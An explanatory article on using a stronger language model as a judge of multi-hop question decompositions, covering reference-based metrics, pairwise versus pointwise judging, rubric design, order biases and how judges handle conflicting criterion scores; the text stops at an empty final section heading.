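# Using a Strong Language Model to Compare Reasoning Decompositions: Rubrics, Order Effects and Checks Against Human Raters

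## Decompositions and why a model is asked to compare them

A reasoning decomposition is an ordered list of smaller questions whose answers together answer a harder question. Language models write these lists when they work through a problem that can't be answered from a single document. Researchers who train these models want to know whether one version writes better lists than another, so they often give two lists to a stronger model and ask which is better. The stronger model is called the judge, and each list is called a candidate.

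### Hard questions and the smaller ones inside them

A question is single-hop if one paragraph or piece of evidence is enough to answer it, and multi-hop if the answer needs several. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, give the example "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" Probably no page states the answer, but a page about each man gives his profession. Asking about each man separately turns one hard question into two easy sub-questions.

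Perez and colleagues built a system that works this way. One model splits the hard question into sub-questions, another answers them, and a third combines those answers into a final one. This raised F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) from 77.0 to 80.1 on HotpotQA, a standard collection of multi-hop questions, and from 65.2 to 76.2 on a version with deliberately misleading paragraphs.

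All of this depends on asking the right sub-questions. *RISE* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model over several rounds on its own generated reasoning, uses a question about two films to show what can go wrong. We use a slightly adapted version throughout: "Which film was released later, *The Book of Eli* or *Fire Birds*?"

Candidate X:

1. What is the release year of *The Book of Eli*?
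2. What is the release year of *Fire Birds*?

Candidate Y:

1. What is the production year of *The Book of Eli*?
2. What is the release year of *Fire Birds*?

*The Book of Eli* was produced in 2009 and released in 2010, so candidate Y leads to a fact that is true but not the one needed. He et al. call this a reasoning decomposition error. They distinguish it from an evidence aggregation error, in which the model mishandles the evidence it has found. In their example, the model mistakes the year *Fire Birds* came out on Blu-ray, 2015, for the year it reached cinemas.

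Checking the final answer would not distinguish X from Y. *Fire Birds* reached cinemas in 1990, so *The Book of Eli* is the later film whether it is dated 2009 or 2010. Candidate X can even lead to a wrong answer if the model answering the sub-questions mistakenly uses the Blu-ray date. Final answers matter, but they depend on that model's skill and on luck as well as on the quality of the list, so someone has to read the list to assess the decomposition itself.

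### Scoring against a reference list

Before models were used as judges, researchers usually compared a model's list with a reference list written by a person. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced Break, the main collection of such references, assembled from 83,978 questions. The paper scored candidates with several automatic metrics, three of which remain in use.

Exact match is 1 if the candidate is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise.

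SARI comes from text simplification. Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016) used it in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Simplification* to compare an input, a system's output and a human reference. A word counts as kept if it appears in all three, added if it appears in the output and the reference but not the input, and deleted if it appears only in the input. For decompositions, the input is the hard question. Wolfson and colleagues look at sequences of up to four words and average the F1 for added sequences, the F1 for kept sequences and the precision for deleted sequences. A higher score is better.

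Graph edit distance (GED) treats each step as a node and draws an edge wherever a step uses the answer to an earlier one. It is the smallest total weight of edits that turn one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph. Adding or removing a node or an edge counts as 1. Replacing one step with another counts as 1 minus the share of their words that align. Lower scores are better. Computing GED exactly is slow, so the public leaderboard on the Allen Institute for AI's *A Question Understanding Benchmark* page uses an approximation. According to the page, the resulting values differ slightly from those in the original paper.

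All three metrics go wrong on the film question. Following the pattern Break uses for a similar pair of films, the reference would be:

1. Return when *The Book of Eli* was released
2. Return when *Fire Birds* was released
3. Return which is the highest of #1, #2

Candidate X is a good decomposition, but its exact match is 0. Turning it into the reference requires adding the third step and the two edges that lead to it, for an edit cost of 3 before counting differences in wording. Candidate Y scores almost the same because it differs from X by one word. If Y's mistake is written in Break's own phrasing, as "Return when *The Book of Eli* was produced", and the other two steps are left as they are, seven of the eight words in that step align with the reference. The edit cost is then about one eighth, so this decomposition scores far better than X even though it contains a wrong question.

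Wolfson and colleagues point out that two decompositions can differ in wording, step order and granularity (how finely they split the question) and still mean the same thing. For example, a request for Thursday flights from Atlanta to Baltimore can be split into five steps or three. They checked 100 outputs of their best model by hand. Half were "high-level" decompositions, a coarser kind that Break uses for questions about text. Of these, 8% matched the reference exactly and another 46% were equivalent in meaning, so exact match credited only about one valid decomposition in seven. Of the finer-grained half, 24% matched exactly and another 30% were equivalent.

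Reference formats also differ a good deal between datasets. In *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, Han and Gardent (2025) fine-tuned the same base model separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three.

| Tested on | Trained on | Exact match | SARI | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break | Break | 0.1845 | 0.8094 | 0.2098 |
| Break | MuSiQue | 0.0000 | 0.4512 | 0.5901 |
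| Break | 2WikiMultihop | 0.0000 | 0.4316 | 0.6070 |
| MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 0.1618 | 0.7429 | 0.2283 |
| MuSiQue | Break | 0.0000 | 0.5421 | 0.4616 |
| MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihop | 0.0108 | 0.4949 | 0.5549 |
| 2WikiMultihop | 2WikiMultihop | 0.8735 | 0.9865 | 0.0197 |
| 2WikiMultihop | Break | 0.0000 | 0.5706 | 0.5458 |
| 2WikiMultihop | MuSiQue | 0.2150 | 0.7419 | 0.4346 |

Some of this collapse may be real failure, since a model trained on one kind of question can be bad at splitting another. But much of it seems to come from a difference in style. Break's annotators could use only words from the question, a short list of function words and references such as "#1", and they wrote commands beginning with "return". MuSiQue mostly uses ordinary questions, such as "Where did the Semitic Phoenicians settle?" A model that has learned one style is very unlikely to reproduce the other word for word.

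A second result from Han and Gardent shows more directly that the metrics can rank systems in the opposite order from their usefulness. On Break, their fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o, which had seen only a few examples, on all three metrics, with an exact match score of 0.1845 against 0.0181. But when Llama 3.1 8B answered the sub-questions that each system had written, GPT-4o's sub-questions led to better final answers, with an F1 of 0.658 against 0.629.

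### Asking a model instead

A judge does not need a reference list. It is given the hard question and the candidates, and it can in principle detect that "production year" is the wrong thing to ask about, no matter how the rest of the list is phrased. But the judge's own preferences now affect the result.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges, and it looked at chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Developers have since trained models specifically to judge; *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus.

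He and colleagues applied the method to decompositions. After each round of training, they had GPT-4o use a rubric of four criteria to compare the new model's decompositions with those of the previous version.

### One at a time or side by side

Researchers can set up a judge in two basic ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one candidate at a time, and the researcher compares the scores afterwards. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both candidates at once and names the better one or declares a tie.

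Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems. They add that pointwise scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more if the judge model changes. In their data, GPT-4 agreed with humans about equally often under both protocols when ties were excluded, but pointwise scoring produced more ties.

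Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked whether pairwise or pointwise judging is more easily swayed by features that should not matter. They used four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. The pointwise judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The pairwise judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the two results, which reduces the effect of position.

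In the main experiment they recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or correcting its errors. Pairwise preferences flipped to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases, and pointwise preferences in about 9%. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting. A capable model's rewrite could be a real improvement, which probably explains some of the flips, but it does not easily explain why the same rewrites affected the pointwise scores so much less.

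They also ran a test in which the right answer was known. Each prompt came with three formatting instructions that a program could check, and the judge assessed only how well a response followed them. When both responses followed all three and differed only in style, pointwise scoring gave a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise comparison gave a tie in 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties. Part of this gap may be a ceiling effect, because a judge that gives top marks freely will produce many ties even if it isn't especially discerning. But when one response broke some of the instructions, both protocols usually identified the better one. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy held steady.

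It is unclear how far this carries over to decompositions. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because GPT models had written or edited the test data, and their controlled test covered only instruction following. A list of short questions also has less room for an assertive or flattering tone than a chatbot's answer. But it can still be longer or more elaborate than necessary, and that might well sway a pairwise judge.

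Pairwise comparison is useful here because successive versions of one model often produce lists that differ by only a word or two, as X and Y do. Read alone, candidate Y looks reasonable, and a pointwise judge could easily give both lists the same score. Side by side, the difference between "production" and "release" is hard to miss. Comparing each version only with the one before it also reduces the number of comparisons, from ten to four for five versions. However, even if each version beats the previous one, the last would not necessarily beat the first. In a separate test with two Llama 3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues found that preferences failed to carry over in this way (A beats B, B beats C, but A does not beat C) in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases.

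He and colleagues used a pairwise comparison, since GPT-4o received both lists before scoring either. They had it score each candidate separately on every criterion and then choose an overall winner. Although the separate scores resemble those from a protocol in which a judge is given one response at a time, there is no reason to assume that they have the robustness Tripathi and colleagues found under that protocol.

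## Writing the criteria

The four criteria that He and colleagues gave GPT-4o are conciseness, rationality, sequencing and goal orientation. Candidate Y can get top marks on all four even though it includes a question about the wrong year.

### What He and colleagues trained and compared

He and colleagues started RISE's training rounds with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 2,400 multi-hop questions, 800 each from the training sets of 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each question, the model repeats three steps:

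1. It writes the next sub-question, given the original question and the sub-questions it has already answered.
2. A search tool fetches relevant passages, and the model uses them to answer the sub-question.
3. The model decides whether the sub-question and its answer are useful. If so, it keeps them. If not, it sets them aside and tries a different sub-question.

The model stops when it has enough information to answer the original question, or after 20 sub-questions. The researchers then fine-tune it on its records of all three steps, weighting each step equally. The fine-tuned model writes more questions in the style of the old ones, and the next round begins. The researchers ran four rounds.

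On 2WikiMultihopQA, 49.4% of the trained model's final answers were correct, compared with 43.5% for the same base model with a search tool but without this training. This gain doesn't show that the decompositions got better, because the training also covered other skills. When the researchers switched decomposition off and let the model answer after a single search, accuracy still rose from round to round.

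Another experiment better isolates the effect of decomposition. When the researchers left the decomposition records out of the first round of training, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 35.8% to 33.9% on HotpotQA and from 11.9% to 11.1% on MuSiQue. Training on decompositions therefore probably helps the final answer. But the experiment covers only one round and doesn't show whether each later version writes better lists than the one before.

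GPT-4o gives a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion (poor, needs improvement, average, good and excellent) and an overall verdict, which can be a tie. He et al. plotted the win rate of each version against its predecessor, and the newer version won more often in every comparison.

He and colleagues posted a preprint of the study in May 2025 and published it in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* that July. Other researchers can repeat the procedure because the preprint includes the full judge prompt, which requires GPT-4o to explain its scores. But the preprint does not report how many pairs GPT-4o compared, whether it was given each pair in both orders, or whether any person checked its verdicts. It also gives no rule for turning the scores into a winner.

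The number of pairs matters a lot. If two versions were equally good, the newer one could easily win 55 of 100 comparisons by chance but would be very unlikely to win 550 of 1,000. For a different experiment, on the model's ability to critique its own steps, He and colleagues do report using 300 examples per dataset in each round.

They also report one check on GPT-4o's judgement, in which it assessed whether its own answers to the starting questions were correct. It was right about 79% of the time. Recognising a wrong answer is a different skill from recognising a bad list of sub-questions, so this is only weak evidence of how reliable the comparison is.

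### The four criteria on the film question

He et al. define the criteria in an appendix, but the judge's prompt doesn't include those definitions. Its output template contains the names of the criteria and a few guiding questions, which are worded differently from the definitions.

| Criterion | Definition in the appendix | Guiding questions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | The list "avoids redundancy while ensuring comprehensiveness" | Does the list avoid needless complexity and still cover everything relevant? Is the explanation clear? |
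| Rationality | The sub-questions are closely related to the original problem | Are the parts logical and directly related to the problem? Do the solutions fit the parts? |
| Sequencing | The sub-questions follow a logical order that helps solve the problem | Is the order logical, easy to follow and efficient? |
| Goal orientation | The list centres on the main objective and leaves out redundant issues that stray from it | Do the sub-questions stay aligned with the goal? Do any redundant ones stray from it? |

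Some of the guiding questions fit a worked solution better than a list of questions. A list such as candidate X has no "solutions" and no "explanation", so a judge has to guess what these words in the guiding questions refer to.

Candidate X deserves a 5 on every criterion. Candidate Y includes a question about the production year, and its scores depend on how the judge interprets the wording. The scores below are plausible for a lenient judge and a strict one.

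| Criterion | X | Y, lenient judge | Y, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rationality | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Sequencing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal orientation | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Y has two short sub-questions and repeats nothing, so a judge that focuses on brevity will give it a 5 for conciseness. But the definition of conciseness also requires comprehensiveness, and Y has no sub-question about when *The Book of Eli* came out. A judge that considers this might give it a 3. A complete list with padding could also get a 3, and readers couldn't tell from the score which problem a list had.

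**Rationality.** Y's first sub-question seems fine under the appendix's wording, because the year a film was made is closely related to the year it was released. The prompt's phrase, "directly related", is a little stricter, but a judge could still accept or reject the sub-question.

The **sequencing** criterion can't separate the candidates here, because the two sub-questions don't depend on each other and either order works. It matters when one sub-question depends on the answer to another. For example, one question in the training prompts is whether the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* come from the same country. The sub-question about who directed *Jaws* has to come before the one about where he is from.

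On goal orientation, Y is clearly aimed at the goal, which is to compare the dates of two films, but a strict judge would object that it compares the wrong dates.

So a lenient judge would give X and Y identical scores. GPT-4o might still name X as the winner, because it is also prompted to say which list is more effective for solving the problem. But that verdict would depend on something none of the four scores measures.

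The rubric also penalizes one kind of fault under several criteria. Suppose candidate Z consists of X's two sub-questions plus "Who directed *Fire Birds*?" Z would lose points for conciseness because the extra question is redundant, for goal orientation because it strays from the objective, and possibly for rationality because it has little to do with release dates. With a lenient judge, Y would then beat Z on two or three criteria and lose on none, even though Z, unlike Y, asks for both facts that the answer depends on.

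Candidate W, a stranger case, has only one entry: "Which film was released later, *The Book of Eli* or *Fire Birds*?" It is short, it could hardly be more closely related to the original question, and a single entry can't be out of order. It would get full marks under a literal reading of the definitions, although it doesn't break the question down at all. GPT-4o would probably detect the problem, but the criteria include no instruction to penalise it.

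These gaps matter more because of how RISE trains the model. In the third step of the loop, the model rejects sub-questions that repeat earlier ones or are irrelevant to the main question. Its instructions are to keep anything that provides useful context, even indirectly. It would probably keep "What is the production year of *The Book of Eli*?" because the question is new and relevant. The training therefore discourages redundant and irrelevant sub-questions, and the rubric penalises the same two faults up to three times. Newer versions could win because they write fewer unnecessary sub-questions, even if they ask for the wrong fact as often as before.

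### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that an imperfect rubric isn't always better than no rubric. They tested judges on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a collection of difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on about 10,200 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which records human preferences between chatbot answers. The judge chose the better response either without a rubric or with one that a model had written for that problem. Every criterion in the rubric was a yes-or-no question, and the response with the higher weighted total won.

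| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the problem alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the problem alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, they lowered both judges' accuracy below chance. Ties may explain part of this drop, because two responses that meet every criterion get equal totals, and counting ties as errors lowers the reported accuracy. But a rubric that produces many ties isn't much use for choosing a winner.

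Letting the model see sample responses before writing the rubric removed most of the harm the rubric caused, but the rubric still did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose by 11 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench and fell slightly in the other three cases.

Shen and colleagues got better results by revising the rubric repeatedly. They start with criteria that a model proposes after seeing the problem and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish them. They then discard any criterion that overlaps heavily with another, and any that favours responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over responses from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, this process increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about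 20.

Their explanation of why overlap hurts is a mathematical one. Suppose each criterion points to the better response more often than not, with some random error. If w is the list of weights, μ the list of each criterion's average edge in the right direction, and Σ the table of how the errors vary together, then

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)).

The fraction is the squared signal divided by the noise, and a larger value means a lower ceiling on the error rate. Now take m criteria with equal weights, the same edge μ, the same error variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The fraction becomes

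mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

With four criteria and uncorrelated errors, this is 4μ²/σ². If the errors correlate at 0.5, it drops to 1.6μ²/σ², so by this measure the four criteria are no more useful than 1.6 independent ones. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and nobody has measured the correlations for He and colleagues' criteria. But conciseness and goal orientation both penalise redundancy, so their errors are likely to correlate.

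These accuracy figures don't transfer directly to decompositions. Shen and colleagues' judges compared complete answers, using a new rubric for every problem, whereas He and colleagues used one rubric for all questions. It is still useful to follow the procedure by writing the criteria while looking at real pairs of decompositions and reworking any criterion on which nearly every list gets the same score.

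A researcher could filter the criteria by comparing lists from an untrained small model with lists from a much stronger one and dropping any criterion that favours the small model. But it would be circular to drop criteria because they favour an older version of the model over a newer one, since the criteria are meant to help determine which version is better.

### A revised rubric

The following rubric addresses the faults that the film question exposed. It has one question per criterion, and each level describes something the judge can count.

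| Criterion | Question for the judge | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Would correct answers to all the sub-questions establish the answer to the main question? | Yes | No: one needed fact is missing, or the list asks for a related fact instead | No: this is true of two or more needed facts |
| Economy | Does the list contain sub-questions that the answer does not need? | None | One | Two or more |
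| Order | Does each sub-question come after those whose answers it uses? | All do | One comes too early | Two or more come too early |
| Simplicity | Can one paragraph or piece of evidence answer each sub-question? | Yes, for all | One needs more | Two or more need more, or the list only repeats the main question |

The word "establish" in the first question is important. Correct answers to Y's sub-questions happen to point to the right film, but they don't establish that it was released later, because a film can come out long after its production. The judge can see this without knowing any dates, just by comparing the wording of the sub-questions with that of the main question.

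The criteria can still overlap. Y's question about the production year asks for something the answer doesn't need and leaves a needed fact missing. Without further instructions, Y would lose one point for economy and another for sufficiency, the same double counting as before. The prompt should therefore add that a sub-question asking for the wrong version of a needed fact counts only under sufficiency.

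With that instruction, the four candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Sufficiency | Economy | Order | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: both release years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y: one production year, one release year | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z: both release years and a director | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| W: the main question repeated | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

X now scores higher than all the others, each of which loses points only on the criterion that identifies its fault. Y and Z both total 11. Most people would consider a wrong fact more serious than an extra question, but the combination rule should account for that difference rather than the criteria.

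No study has tested this rubric. Its fixed counts are harsh on long lists, since two unnecessary sub-questions out of ten are less of a problem than two out of three. The judge also has to work out which facts the answer depends on, and it may get this wrong for a question with four or five hops.

A researcher who has a reference decomposition can make that part easier by writing criteria for the individual question. For the film question, the two criteria would be whether the list asks when *The Book of Eli* was released and whether it asks when *Fire Birds* was released. X passes both and Y fails the first, with hardly any room for a lenient reading. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (2025) makes a related argument that generic criteria miss requirements specific to law. This approach needs a reference for every question, which using a judge was supposed to make unnecessary. The candidate does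 not have to match the reference word for word, though, so the approach avoids the problems of exact match and graph edit distance.

### One call or several

Once the criteria are written, the researcher can ask the judge about all of them at once or in separate calls. *DecompEval* (2023) split the evaluation of a text into a series of sub-questions. On computer-written descriptions of restaurants and hotels, it matched human scores better than other methods that needed no special training. In *DnA-Eval*, Li, Liu and colleagues argued that the usual practice of prompting a judge once for a final decision reveals little about how the model evaluates. They broke the judging into stages and then combined the results.

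Later evidence is less encouraging for the more elaborate forms of splitting. *SESSE* (2026) collects the mistakes that a judge makes on practice examples and derives sub-questions from them. For each sub-question, the judge answers that response A is better, that response B is better, or that the question doesn't apply. The paper compares this method with a single overall judgement in which the model reasons before it answers. This baseline is demanding but fair, because if the model didn't reason first, the extra reasoning alone could account for any gain from splitting.

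With capable judges, the difference between the two methods on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, was not statistically significant. The split version needed about 282 model calls per example, but it showed which kinds of sub-question went wrong, which a single verdict can't. It fell furthest behind the single verdict on reasoning and code, where the judge has to check whether a whole derivation is correct or whether a program runs.

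Something similar probably applies to decompositions. A judge could check the sub-questions one at a time and find each relevant and clear, including the one about the production year. Sufficiency depends on the whole list, so checking the sub-questions separately could make it harder to notice that the list is insufficient.

A milder form of splitting keeps the same criteria but uses a separate call for each. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares this with scoring every criterion in one call. The single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the judge's answers less consistent across repeated calls in seven of eight. It also made Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, more lenient, so that the model passed more of the responses that met a criterion but also more of those that did not. GPT-OSS 20B changed less, and the effect on the systems that used the judgements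 was limited.

He et al. asked for all eight scores, the explanations and the verdict in one call. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5 3B, so the loss from combining them may be small. With four criteria, scoring each one separately takes four times as many calls, which is affordable for a few hundred pairs. It makes sense to try both on a small sample and keep the single call if the scores barely change.

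### The order of criteria and score levels

The order in which a rubric lists its criteria and score levels affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open models that scored chatbot answers, stories and summaries.

They began with the score levels. When a prompt lists five levels with a description of each, choosing a score is much like answering a multiple-choice question, and a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. This is hard to detect directly, since a judge may often pick the fourth option simply because most of the texts deserve a 4.

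Their solution, balanced permutation, scores each text ten times with the levels in different orders. Five of the orders are rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1), and the other five are rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every level then appears twice in every position, so a judge unaffected by position will choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts.

Most of the judges favored options in certain positions. On a collection of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS 120B was close to even. Since the direction of the bias depends on the model, no single order avoids it for every judge.

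The number of levels also affects the bias. Xu and colleagues tried scales of two, three, five and nine levels, and for five of the six judges the bias was smallest with three or five. This supports using three levels in the revised rubric rather than a scale of 1 to 9, even though the longer scale may seem more precise.

In another experiment the researchers kept the scale fixed and changed the order of the criteria. The judge scored four or six criteria in one prompt, from 1 to 5, without a description of each level, which is closer to what He and colleagues did. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points. Averaged over the criteria, the gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts.

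A shift of 0.80 points could easily decide a comparison between two lists that differ by one word, but the effect on a pairwise verdict could be much smaller. The judges in this experiment saw one text at a time. When two candidates share a prompt, changing the order of the criteria may raise or lower both scores together and leave the difference between them unchanged. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

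They tested how the order of the score levels affects the choice between candidates. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by their average score over the ten balanced orders, and again by their average over ten runs in the usual order. The two rankings had different top responses on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS 120B, which had the least position bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

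Some of these changes probably come from broken ties. The researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time. Ten runs in one order would therefore tend to give the same whole number, and several responses could tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which separate them. Even so, a winner that depends on how a tie is broken is unreliable.

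The remedy is cheap. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, and a few were enough. Xu and colleagues measured how far each method improved the match with human scores, and took the gain from all ten balanced orders of the score levels as 100%:

| Method | Model calls per text | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 0% |
| The same fixed order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
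| Three different orders | 3 | 70% |
| Five different orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten balanced orders | 10 | 100% |

With the same number of calls, balancing the order of the score levels instead of fixing it significantly improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Balancing the order of the criteria did so in 6 of 12. In the remaining cases, the difference was too small to be sure of. Judges with a strong bias benefited most.

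With the revised rubric, a researcher could judge each pair five times, shuffling the criteria and the levels each time, and average the scores. Each level should keep its number and description, so that only its place in the list changes.

Changing the prompt is less effective than shuffling. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference, and rewriting the list of levels as ordinary prose increased the bias by about a fifth. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. For decompositions, these could be a list that deserves a 3 and a list that deserves a 1 on the same criterion. With the examples, the bias was still statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations, so they work better alongside shuffling than in place of it.

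## From criterion scores to a winner

The prompt from He and colleagues includes no rule for turning the scores into a verdict, so GPT-4o determines how much each criterion counts.

### How weights change the winner

Suppose two lists, A and B, get these scores:

| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 5 | 3 |
| Rationality | 3 | 5 |
| Sequencing | 4 | 4 |
| Goal orientation | 4 | 4 |

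A common combination rule is a weighted total. With a weight of 0.25 on every criterion, both lists score 4 and the result is a tie. A researcher who cares most about whether the sub-questions bear on the problem might choose weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 instead:

A: 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.6

B: 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.4

Now B wins. If the researcher swaps the weights of conciseness and rationality, A wins by 4.4 to 3.6. The lists score the same on the other two criteria, so A's lead is always 2 × (weight of conciseness − weight of rationality). The winner depends on which of those two criteria matters more. The RISE prompt doesn't specify which, so GPT-4o could name A, B or a tie without contradicting it.

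Enough pairs like this can change an experiment's result. In 100 comparisons, for example, the newer version might be clearly better in 40, the older one clearly better in 30, and the scores identical in 10, with the other 20 resembling A and B. If a tie counts as half a win, the newer version's win rate is 55% if those 20 pairs count as ties, 65% if they all go to the newer version, and 45% if they all go to the older one.

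### When the scores support a winner

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this problem silent value completion. A judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and doesn't state the extra assumption that the choice requires. The term describes only the verdict, not what happens inside the model.

They test for it by looking at every set of weights that the rubric allows. Let x₁ to x₄ be A's score minus B's on each criterion, which here gives 2, −2, 0 and 0. For weights w₁ to w₄ that add up to 1, A's lead is

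w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄.

The researcher finds the smallest and largest values this lead can take. If both are above zero, the rubric supports A, and if both are below zero, it supports B. Otherwise it supports neither.

If the only restriction is that every weight must be at least 0.1, A's lead can be anywhere from −1.2 to 1.2, so the scores don't support a winner. If the researcher also requires rationality to weigh at least 0.1 more than conciseness, the range shrinks to between −1.2 and −0.2, and B wins. Requiring only that rationality weigh at least as much as conciseness wouldn't be enough, because that still allows equal weights and therefore a tie.

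Under the strict Pareto rule, a list wins only if it scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. The rule uses no weights, so it doesn't assume that a point on one criterion is worth the same as a point on another, as an equally weighted total does. But it can't decide conflicts, which are pairs where each list scores higher on at least one criterion.

### Do judges notice that there is no winner?

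Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to find out. It uses simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. In one example, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. Answer A includes the two required supporting facts but exceeds the word limit, while answer B stays within the limit but omits one fact. A program writes and checks the answers, so the researchers know the correct scores.

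In the main experiment, the judges saw only a list of five entries, not the answers themselves. Each entry stated that A was better, that B was better or that the two were the same. The prompt stated the strict Pareto rule and told the judges to answer "underdetermined" if the entries conflicted. It also banned inferred weights, priorities and majority votes.

Six open models judged 4,200 pairs with reasoning switched off. They made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or the 289 pairs with identical scores. But on the 1,345 pairs with conflicting scores, all six sometimes named a winner anyway.

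| Judge | Conflicts in which it named a winner |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.9% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10.4% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.1% |

The same models named a winner far more often with an ordinary prompt. When they read the answers and only had to say which was better overall, with ties allowed, each named a winner in at least 96.6% of a subset of 849 conflicts. Naming a winner broke no instruction here, but this prompt is much closer to what He and colleagues asked of GPT-4o.

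The researchers also repeated the main experiment with A and B swapped. Across the six models, a model picked the same answer both times despite a conflict in 577 cases. In all 577, it picked the answer that led on more criteria, as if it had taken the majority vote that the prompt banned. When the two answers led on equally many criteria, the models never picked the same one in both orders, and every winner they named was the answer labelled A.

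The two lists in the worked example are evenly matched in this way because each scores higher on one criterion. If GPT-4o behaves like these smaller models, its choice between two such lists could depend on which comes first.

Letting the models reason before they answered almost eliminated the problem. Pan and colleagues ran three models on all 243 possible combinations of five entries, written in three different notations. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts with reasoning off, and in 2 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, they also got every non-conflicting case right, so they didn't avoid the error by never naming a winner.

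But reasoning doesn't help if the rubric doesn't say how to handle trade-offs. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger reasoning model, the actual answers for 200 conflicts in both orders. With the strict Pareto rule in the prompt, it named no winner in any of the 400 judgements. Without any instruction about trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 (44%), even though its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 400 judgements (29.8%), it named a winner without stating an assumption that would justify the choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which might explain part of the difference.

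Reasoning doesn't guarantee the right scores either. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements on these pairs, despite having the strict Pareto rule. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict. Getting a judge's scores to match a particular person's is a separate problem from combining them.

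### What it costs to decide more pairs

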